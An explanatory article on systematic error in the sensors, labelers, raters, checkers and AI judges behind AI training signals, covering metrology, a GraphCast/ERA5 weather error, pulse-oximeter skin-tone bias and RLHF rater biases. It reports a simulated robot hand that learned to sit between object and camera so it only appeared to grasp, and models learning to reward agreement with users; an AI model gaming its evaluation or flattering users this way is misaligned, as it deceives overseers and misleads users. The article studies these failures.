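# Systematic error in the sensors, labelers and raters that produce AI training signals

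## What is systematic error, and which instruments produce training signals?

An AI model learns by adjusting itself to fit readings, such as the pixels a camera recorded, the category a worker typed in, the answer a rater picked or the result of a test program. Here, an instrument is anything whose output is used as a reading of something else, whether it is a thermometer, a person or another AI model. All instruments make errors. Random errors vary in direction, so averaging many readings reduces them. Systematic errors, also called biases, recur in the same direction under the same conditions, and averaging does not remove them. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice; a kitchen scale that reads ten grams high is biased. A model that learns from biased readings learns the bias along with the information.

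### The vocabulary of measurement

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organizations, publishes the official dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines the true value of a quantity as the value consistent with the quantity's definition, and adds that in practice nobody can know it. Error is the measured value minus a reference value. The error is unknown if the reference is the true value, but anyone can compute it if the reference is a value they can look up, such as the agreed mass of a standard weight.

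Systematic error is the component of measurement error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the component that varies unpredictably. (JCGM reserves "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but statisticians and AI researchers generally use the word for the error itself.) Trueness is the closeness between the reference value and the average of infinitely many repeated readings, so it depends only on systematic error. Precision is the closeness of repeated readings to one another, which depends on random error. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams high has excellent precision but poor trueness. Both kinds of error reduce accuracy, which is the closeness of a measured value to the true value.

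Precision always refers to stated conditions, and those conditions determine which errors look systematic. JCGM distinguishes repeatability conditions (same procedure, same operator, same instrument, same place, a short time) from reproducibility conditions, under which places, operators and instruments differ. Suppose one rater is harsher than her colleagues. If she alone scores the answers, her harshness is a systematic error. If a thousand raters share the work, some harsh and some lenient, her harshness acts as a random error and largely averages out. Errors common to all the raters, such as those caused by the instructions they all read, remain systematic.

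Calibration is the usual remedy. It involves comparing an instrument's readings with the known values of measurement standards, then using the relation between them to convert later readings into results. Calibration requires a standard, and a correction can compensate only for a known systematic error.

Much of this vocabulary presupposes quantities, but many training signals are categories, such as "spam" and "not spam", which can't be subtracted from each other. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on such "nominal properties". It treats assigning a category as an "examination", with its own standards, calibration and uncertainty. Metrologists have begun to consider AI in similar terms. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop in November 2025 pointed to the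 value of metrological principles for assuring the quality of AI data, and to the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification. For a category, a systematic error is a recurring confusion, as when a labeler regularly labels wolves as "dog".

### Why more readings do not remove a bias

For a quantity, the usual model of a reading has three parts:

$$\text{reading}_i = \text{truth} + \text{bias}(\text{conditions}) + \text{noise}_i$$

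The noise has an average of zero and a variance $\sigma^2$, and it is independent from one reading to the next. Take $n$ readings under the same conditions and average them. The error of that average is the bias $b$ plus the average of the noise. Squaring it gives the square of the bias, the square of the average noise, and a cross term that vanishes in expectation because the noise has mean zero. The expected square of the average noise is $\sigma^2/n$. Hence

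$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{mean} - \text{truth})^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the noise term contains $n$. Consider a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high on average, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A single reading has an expected squared error of 4 + 25 = 29. The average of 100 readings has an expected squared error of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the average of 10,000 readings has one of 4.0025. The first 100 readings therefore remove nearly all the error that averaging can remove. An unbiased thermometer with the same scatter would reach an expected squared error of about 4 after six readings.

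The extra readings also do some harm by narrowing the apparent uncertainty. The average of 10,000 readings has a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, so an analyst who ignores the bias would claim to know the temperature to within about a tenth of a degree but be wrong by two degrees.

The words "of conditions" in the formula matter as much as the bias itself, because a bias that varies with conditions can distort comparisons. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), which brings measurement theory from the social sciences into computer science, uses the example of a person's height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler converge on the true height, but self-reports on dating websites do not. A study the paper cites found that men and women both overstate their height, and that men do so more often and by more. If everyone added the same two centimeters, comparisons between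 people would still be accurate, because a constant offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. An offset that depends on who is reporting does not cancel, and in this case it exaggerates the difference between men and women. Training signals very often consist of comparisons, so the biases that do damage are mostly those that affect some items more than others.

### The instruments behind a training signal

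Hardt and Recht (2021) write in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that "all data stems from some measurement process". They distinguish what one wants to measure from the procedure that measures it, such as temperature from a thermometer or mathematical ability from a mathematics exam. The same distinction applies to each instrument that produces AI training signals.

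| Instrument | What people want to know | What the instrument records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A physical state, such as a temperature or a distance | An electrical signal, converted to a number |
| Labeler | The category an item belongs to | The category a person chose from a list |
| Rater | Which of two answers is better, or how good one is | The choice or score a person gave after reading |
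| Reward model | How good an answer is | A number that predicts raters' choices |
| Checker | Whether an answer is correct | A match with an answer key, or a run of tests without failures |
| AI judge | How good an answer is | The score or verdict a language model produces for a grading prompt |

Even the sensor, the simplest of these instruments, can disturb what it measures. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery under test. The error is in the same direction each time the measurement is repeated, and an engineer who knows the internal resistances of the battery and the meter can calculate a correction.

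Supervised learning uses both sensors and labelers. A model receives many inputs, each with a label, and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is an early and simple example. As Hardt and Recht describe it, 400 photosensors turned an image into a 20-by-20 grid of pixels, and the machine computed a weighted sum of the pixels to sort the image into one of two classes. Whenever its output disagreed with a training image's label, it adjusted the weights to reduce the disagreement. If the label was wrong and the output right, this adjustment moved the weights in the wrong direction.

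Labels work when a person can name an item's category. No list of categories captures what makes a good reply to a request for advice, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for such tasks. Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer from each pair. A reward model then learns to predict those picks by scoring each answer. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's original behavior.

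The link between picks and scores is commonly the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

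This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a rater who is equally generous to all answers does no harm. But the formula has no term for bias, and it treats every departure from a fixed preference as noise around the score. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores put the longer answer 0.41 points ahead, although the correct gap is zero. More comparisons by the same kind of rater would make the 0.41 estimate more precise without moving it toward zero.

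A reward model thus inherits its raters' errors and adds its own, since it has to predict how raters would have judged answers they never saw. Metrologists call a sequence in which each instrument is calibrated against the previous one a calibration hierarchy, and JCGM notes that uncertainty necessarily increases along it. In a laboratory the sequence starts from a reference such as a measurement standard, whereas in RLHF it starts from the raters' opinions.

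Developers can do without raters when answers are plainly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker returns a reward of 1 or 0 for each, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This avoids some human bias, but a checker only checks whether an answer matches the expected one or passes a set of tests, which is not quite the same as being correct. It can fail a right answer in an unexpected format (a false negative) and pass a program with a fault that no test covers (a false positive). Because a checker usually returns the same verdict on the same answer, it has almost no noise, so nearly all its error is systematic and running it again would not help.

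AI judges can replace several of these instruments. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for them: evaluating model outputs, improving models through reward modeling or feedback during training, and annotating or generating data. A judge's verdict may vary from run to run, and averaging repeated runs reduces that part of its error. Tendencies that come from its training or from the wording of the grading prompt are present in every run.

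### Repeatable readings of the wrong thing

There is a settled answer to what an instrument should measure for temperature, but not for helpfulness or quality, and the social sciences have better tools for this problem. Jacobs and Wallach use the term "construct" for an abstraction that cannot be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. To measure a construct, a researcher must operationalize it by choosing observable things to represent it and assuming how they relate to it. If income represents socioeconomic status, the measurement will be wrong for a wealthy artist with a low income, even if the income is recorded accurately.

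They judge such measurements on reliability and validity. Reliability, roughly what statisticians call precision, means that similar inputs, perhaps at different times, give similar outputs. One New York City teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 under a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 a year later. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity is roughly the absence of bias, so a valid measurement captures the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, that it has to be argued for, and that no single test can certify it.

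A measurement can be entirely reliable and still invalid. Some American health programs for patients with complex needs chose whom to enroll using models that treated the cost of past care as a proxy for the need for care. Costs can be measured very consistently, but patients with poor access to care have lower costs than equally sick patients with better access. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had radically different past costs, and that only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. More years of billing records would have made the cost estimates more stable without correcting this error.

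Raters can fail in the same way. A rater who always picks the more confident-sounding of two answers will make the same choice if she sees the pair again next month. She would get a perfect score on a test of repeatability, and a reward model could easily predict her choices. But if the developers wanted to know which answer is correct, they have instead recorded, without error, which one sounds more confident.

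Vague instructions create a further difficulty because they don't fully define the construct being measured. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from a definition's limited detail "definitional uncertainty" and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of the thing defined. Two careful raters may disagree about which answer is "better" because one judges correctness and the other judges tone. Neither has then made an error, and only a decision about what "better" should mean would settle the disagreement.

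AI judges inherit this problem from the people they imitate. Researchers mostly validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which is called convergent validity. This evidence is only as good as the human scores. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such correlations can give a false sense of security. For example, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend would probably correlate well with other such scores if all of them counted arrests instead of crimes. Chehbouni and colleagues apply the point to AI judges and argue that the human judgments may be invalid, since studies of text quality have defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

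Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers tested AI judges against those ratings but gave the judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. They often showed the judges one summary at a time. A high correlation under these conditions is evidence that the two sets of scores move together, but not that both measure fluency. Both could instead reflect, say, a preference for tidy prose.

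## How do sensor errors reach the models trained on them?

A sensor's readings can enter training as a model's inputs, as the targets it learns to reproduce, or as the evidence a person uses to choose a label. Sensor errors are easier to trace than errors of judgment because a better instrument often exists for comparison. In the cases below, errors in a weather archive, a medical device and a camera had very different effects on the models trained on their data.

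### Noon temperatures in a morning weather map

ERA5 is a reanalysis, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1950, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It blends past observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model, which fill the gaps between instruments. Google DeepMind trained its AI weather model GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Training penalized the squared difference between its prediction and ERA5.

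In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study GraphCast's mistakes over a single six-hour step and found an error in ERA5. On about 7 percent of dates between 2014 and 2016, GraphCast's 06:00 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 degrees Celsius colder than ERA5's, across an area roughly 1,000 kilometers wide.

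ERA5's temperature two meters above the ground comes from a separate step, which adjusts a background forecast toward station readings. For each point on the map, the procedure takes the 50 nearest stations, computes the difference between each reading and the forecast, and adds a weighted sum of those differences to the forecast. It discards any reading more than 7.5 degrees from the forecast. If a station has no reading for the required hour, it uses that station's closest reading within three hours, or the later one if two are equally close.

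A cluster of Ethiopian stations often skip the 06:00 UTC report (9 a.m. local time) and report at local noon instead. The procedure then compares a noon temperature with a 9 a.m. forecast. The quality check usually rejects the reading because the gap exceeds 7.5 degrees. On days when the temperature climbs less, the reading can pass and make the map too warm, so the check removes the most obvious errors and keeps the more plausible ones. Stations are sparse in the region, so a few late reports affect a large area. Many of the stations also report at 6 a.m., which would make the map too cold, but the procedure gives priority to later readings. The error is therefore always warm, which makes it systematic even though it appears on only some days.

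When a model disagrees with its training data, either could be wrong. Christensen and colleagues checked whether GraphCast was missing a brief weather event that ERA5 had captured, and found no trace of one. Cloud cover, precipitation, evaporation and humidity in ERA5 had similar distributions on affected and unaffected days, and the jumps did not appear in the temperature of the ground or of the air higher up. ECMWF's own background forecasts also resembled GraphCast's, though this would have been weak evidence by itself because GraphCast learned from data that ECMWF's forecasting model had helped to produce. The ECMWF researchers on the team then traced the jumps to the late reports.

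ERA5's published uncertainty was a poor indicator of large discrepancies. ECMWF runs ten lower-resolution versions of the reanalysis and uses the spread among them to estimate how uncertain a value is. On the 10% of days with the largest discrepancies, the typical discrepancy was 3.0 degrees, but the spread was 0.51 degrees, compared with about 0.45 on other days. The ten versions mainly represent random errors.

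GraphCast learned only a little of the error. On unaffected days, its 06:00 forecasts for the region were 0.14 degrees too warm on average, a warmer bias than in 98.8 percent of randomly chosen land areas of the same size, although cold biases that large are fairly common. Christensen and colleagues also checked forecasts that started from a map with the spurious warmth, typically about 3 degrees. Six hours later, these forecasts were 0.15 degrees too cold on average, compared with 0.045 degrees too cold for forecasts from normal maps.

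This is largely because the error is rare. Training on squared differences pushes a prediction toward the average of the targets that follow similar inputs, and GraphCast's inputs contain nothing about which stations will report late. If an error of 3 degrees occurs unpredictably on 7 percent of mornings, the forecast that minimizes the squared differences is about 0.2 degrees too warm every morning, close to the 0.14 degrees observed.

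The falsely warm maps were also inconsistent with the rest of the input, because the air above had not warmed. Only 0.2 percent of fields still had the error at 12:00, so training repeatedly paired a bad 06:00 input with a good 12:00 target, and GraphCast could learn from these pairs to discount the jump. Christensen and colleagues see a hint that it identified the inconsistency, since the error is more likely on days with a small daily temperature range and so is not purely random. They may be right, but GraphCast could have produced these results without learning much physics.

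The error also affects evaluation. Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) point out in *WeatherReal* that developers have mostly tested AI weather models against the same kind of reanalysis they trained them on. On an affected morning, such a test lowers GraphCast's score for a correct forecast. *WeatherReal* offers station readings as an alternative benchmark. But raw station data contain many faults, and part of the screening for those faults compares the readings with ERA5, so the new benchmark is not fully independent of reanalysis.

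### Skin pigment and blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. It shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) through the tissue. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs the two wavelengths in a different proportion from hemoglobin that doesn't, so the ratio of the absorptions indicates the saturation. A calibration equation converts the ratio into a percentage, and it is fitted to data from people whose true saturation was measured in blood samples.

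Skin pigment also absorbs light, weakening the red signal more than the infrared. Tobin and Jubran (2022) recall in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* that they reported larger errors in Black patients in 1990 and attributed them to calibration data drawn largely from white subjects. The direction of the error is hard to predict from the optics alone, since dark skin usually makes readings too high but black nail varnish makes them too low.

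*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five home oximeters with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. It measured skin color with an optical instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin.

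Even a small oximeter error can matter, because patients and doctors act on thresholds and many readings lie close to them. Martin and colleagues measured how often oximeters showed a reassuring value above 94 percent when the true saturation was 92 percent or lower. Across the five devices, the rate ranged from 7.6 to 62.2 percent for darker skin and from 1.2 to 26.9 percent for lighter skin. False alarms, however, became rarer as skin got darker.

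The standard measure of oximeter accuracy hides this problem because it combines bias and scatter into one number, the square root of the average squared error. If the scatter is 3 points, a bias of 1 point raises the measure only from 3 to about 3.2. The international standard that Martin and colleagues describe relies on this one measure and requires observations from only ten people, with no rule about skin tone. The US FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes testing across skin tones. According to Martin and colleagues, the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points, as large as the worst they found.

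American hospital records show a similar pattern. A 2020 study counted cases in which the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent saturation while the true level was below 88 percent, and found rates of 11.4 percent for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reports the same error in 18.3 percent of Black, 20.9 percent of Hispanic and 13.0 percent of white patients hospitalized with COVID-19.

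Not every study finds a large difference. In *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*, Khanna, Beard and colleagues (2023) pooled nine studies of a sensor made by GE HealthCare, which employed some of them. The largest gap in average error between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups was 0.28 points. But the 131 subjects were healthy volunteers, and the analysis excluded readings taken when blood flow to the finger was very low, which is common in intensive care and can worsen the pigment bias. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, which covers 579 patients at one institution, also reports no clinically significant association between error and graded skin pigment. The bias evidently depends on the device and the patient, so a training set pooled from many hospitals probably mixes several biases.

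### What clinical models do with oximeter readings

*Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos et al., 2024) tested the effect on models directly. The study used records of 34,252 patients in US intensive care units, with oximeter readings and blood measurements taken within five minutes of each other. It trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the oximeter reading or the blood measurement. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model with blood measurements predicted 63 percent of in-hospital deaths, and the model with oximeter readings predicted 59 percent. The falsely high readings led the model to underestimate how sick patients were, as they do with doctors.

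This shows that a sensor's errors can pass through a model into its predictions, but it does not show a racial disparity in those predictions. Black patients had hidden oxygen shortages more often than white patients (3.8 versus 2.8 percent), but the two models' performance on Black patients did not differ significantly. Recorded race is an imprecise proxy for skin tone, which may have made a real effect look smaller. Sorting patients by the size of the discrepancy also picks up random errors, since any oximeter will sometimes read 3 points high by chance.

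Other routes to harm are plausible but unproven. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess whether a patient's recorded race was Black or white, using 844 patients from each group matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Given a random pair with one patient from each group, models using oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate could tell which was which 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Replacing the oximeter readings with arterial measurements lowered this to 60 percent. A clinical model could therefore extract some information about race from the oximeter's readings. It might use that information to treat groups unequally or, if its training labels were accurate, to compensate for the oximeter's bias, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

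A model can also learn from the decisions of clinicians who relied on an oximeter. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how much differences in oxygen measurements contributed to racial differences in the use of mechanical ventilation. The effect on how often Black patients received ventilation was under half a percentage point. The effect on its duration was larger, at 2.3 extra hours in one US database and 7.4 in another. These estimates depend on a causal diagram and would be wrong if an unrecorded factor influenced both the oxygen readings and the other measurements. The study examined clinicians' decisions, so the effect on a model that imitates them remains an inference.

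A model can show less of a bias than its labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a system that estimates oxygen saturation from breathing and radio signals, with oximeter readings as its training targets. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black subjects than for white subjects, and the system's estimates differed less between the two groups. This is probably because breathing contains little information about skin color, so the system could not learn which subjects had inflated targets. If so, it would have spread the average bias over everyone instead of removing it. The paper compared the estimates with oximeter readings, not blood samples, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the estimates were more accurate.

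### Why subtracting a group average fails

Subtracting the average error from pulse oximeter readings would correct the average overestimate for Black patients, but their errors would still be more scattered than those for white patients. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) examined 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*. The average error was 2.60 points for Black patients and 1.58 for white patients. Errors exceeded 10 points in 8.1 percent of readings for Black patients and 4.9 percent for white patients.

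Adjusting readings by group can correct a difference in average error, but not a difference in scatter. Patwari and colleagues considered an alarm that sounds when the reading falls below 88.5. It detected 30 percent of low-oxygen episodes (true saturation below 88 percent) in white patients and 22 percent in Black patients. Raising the threshold to 90.5 for Black patients, equivalent to subtracting 2 points from their readings, increased detection to 29.4 percent. But it also raised their false alarm rate from 2.8 to 4.0 percent, while the rate for white patients stayed at 2.5. For Asian patients, a one-point shift came close to matching both rates, although there was much less data.

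The extra scatter has at least two causes. Pigment weakens the red signal, which makes the measurement noisier. Skin tone also varies widely within a racial category, so one person's bias may be well above or below the group's average. An accurate reading from a Black patient would be 2.6 points too low after the subtraction. The bias also changes with the patient's oxygen saturation. All five devices that Martin and colleagues tested read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would make some high readings less accurate.

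### A robot hand in front of a camera

Paul Christiano and colleagues helped establish RLHF with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one in which better things happened. For several of the robots, the instructions included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sensible, but it leaves anything the camera conceals out of the judgment.

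OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A camera image is flat, so two scenes that differ only in depth can look nearly the same. From this angle, a hand around the object was hard to tell apart from a hand in front of it.

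The camera recorded the scene accurately and the raters judged the image reasonably, but the combination did not measure grasping. More raters watching the same clips would have made the same mistake. OpenAI improved the measurement by adding visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to judge. The story is an anecdote without an error rate, but it illustrates how a model can learn to exploit a measurement error. The robot's behavior determined what the camera recorded, so training could move the hand to wherever the error produced the most reward. The weather and oximeter cases lack this danger because Ethiopia's weather and a patient's skin do not change in response to a model.

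### Intermittent and constant errors

The Ethiopian error was discovered because it was absent on most mornings and inconsistent with other parts of ERA5. If the noon readings had passed the check every day and made every morning map 3 degrees too warm, GraphCast would have learned those warm mornings as normal. Its forecasts would then have matched ERA5, and comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Averaging reduces a 3-degree error to a 0.2-degree shift in the forecasts when the error occurs on 7 percent of days, but an error that occurs every day shifts them by the full 3 degrees.

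The pigment-related part of an oximeter's error is closer to this constant case. It recurs each time the same patient wears the same device, and other vital signs don't track oxygen saturation closely enough to reveal an error of a point or two. Martins and colleagues could study it only because clinicians had also drawn arterial blood. The camera's blind spot was also present in every clip from that angle, and a second view from the side would have exposed it.

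An error's rarity protects a model from learning it only if the model can't predict the error from its inputs. If GraphCast had also received a list of the stations that were going to report late, it could have learned to forecast the spurious warmth on the days it appeared in the data, and doing so would have lowered its training loss.

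## What systematic errors do human labelers and raters make?

No physical test can show which of two replies is more helpful, so researchers have studied raters' errors by using questions with checkable answers, or by changing one feature of a reply and observing how the ratings changed. They have found several biases that recur across raters, ratings that don't reflect a stable opinion, and disagreements in which it is unclear whether anyone is wrong.

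### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether it contained particular errors, such as false statements. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. Because changing the tone could also change how many errors an answer actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

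Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no tone instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

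Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not show bias. But factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did, as one would expect if raters often miss factual errors.

Asking for separate ratings of accuracy, relevance and so on does not fully solve the problem. In another part of the study, crowdworkers saw some answers that belonged to a different question. More than 97 percent of the time they rated the misplaced answer below the one beside it, so they were paying attention. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their bad overall impression of an answer apparently affected their judgment of its factual accuracy.

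### A preference for agreement

Raters also tend to choose answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers working for Anthropic chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

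$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in scores computed from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

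Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The analysis is correlational, so agreeable answers may have been better in ways that the 23 features did not measure.

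A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, so the truth was known. Crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected and explained it. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Flattery does not explain their mistakes, because the false answers agreed with someone else. The workers failed to detect strong but false arguments, which the researchers had selected by using a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

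Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both how much each answer agreed with the user and how valid the user's claim was. They used an AI judge, which matched the majority of human graders on 92 percent of 299 test items. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

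| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on answers from competing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, the hh-rlhf raters chose the one that agreed more 59 percent of the time. Much of this preference was appropriate, since it was often strongest where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly penalized it. The bias evidently depends on the raters and their task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point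 out that even if raters reward agreement because the users' claims are valid, a model trained on their choices could learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

### Beliefs about the model

Suppose a rater compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, and worse if it sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use this example to argue that preferences depend on how capable raters believe the model to be. A rater who knows that the car sometimes swerves is right to prefer the longer route. The error comes from a false belief about the car's ability, and it is systematic if many raters share that belief.

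In a simplified setting with noise-free preferences, they proved a limit on the damage. If a rater misjudges the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained model's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a misjudgment can cost up to 100 times its own size, because the model may repeat the bad action many times.

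An online experiment with 259 people tested whether beliefs affect real choices. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015).

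The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each video group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. After attention checks and balancing group sizes, the analysis covered only 138 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Participants' written comments suggest that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car. But a crash might make people more cautious whatever they think of the car, so this is modest evidence that beliefs about a model influence ratings of it.

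### Pay, time and instructions

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement among annotators, reviews how working conditions affect their answers. Flat payment per item encourages speed, because careful workers earn less per hour. Bonuses for accuracy can help if the criteria are clear and the task is not too hard. Strict limits on viewing time reduce performance, and long sessions without breaks make answers more variable.

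Haste makes ratings more variable, which mostly averages out, but it could also cause errors that don't average out if it leads everyone to the same shortcut. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters rely on superficial properties because checking facts takes effort. If so, time pressure should strengthen the bias toward assertive answers. Their experiment did not vary the time available, so this remains a guess.

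Accuracy bonuses need an answer key. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a scheme in which each worker compares nine pairs of answers. Two of the pairs are hidden checks, and workers who get both right earn a bonus. The bonus discourages carelessness, but it also rewards workers for reproducing any bias in the key.

Better instructions and tools seem to improve human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model's benchmark score. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of what each task required, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI models. Many errors by unaided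 raters may therefore come from facts they couldn't check. However, a higher score means only that the reward model agrees more closely with the benchmark's own labels.

Some researchers have tried to train raters to judge the way a reward-learning algorithm assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned to judge paths through a simple grid using the formula the algorithm assumes. Such training can reduce the mismatch between people and the algorithm, but it also changes what the ratings measure, because participants are applying a rule they were taught.

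### Help from AI

AI tools can give raters facts, but they can also introduce their own biases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled text on subjective questions, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly toward the model's. Grading the model against the labels it had influenced raised its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

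People who review AI output don't necessarily spend longer on it when it is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked annotations, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. They spent an average of 54 seconds on incorrect annotations and 55 seconds on correct ones. Of the four types of planted error, they corrected simple slips such as confused digits most often, 82 percent of the time.

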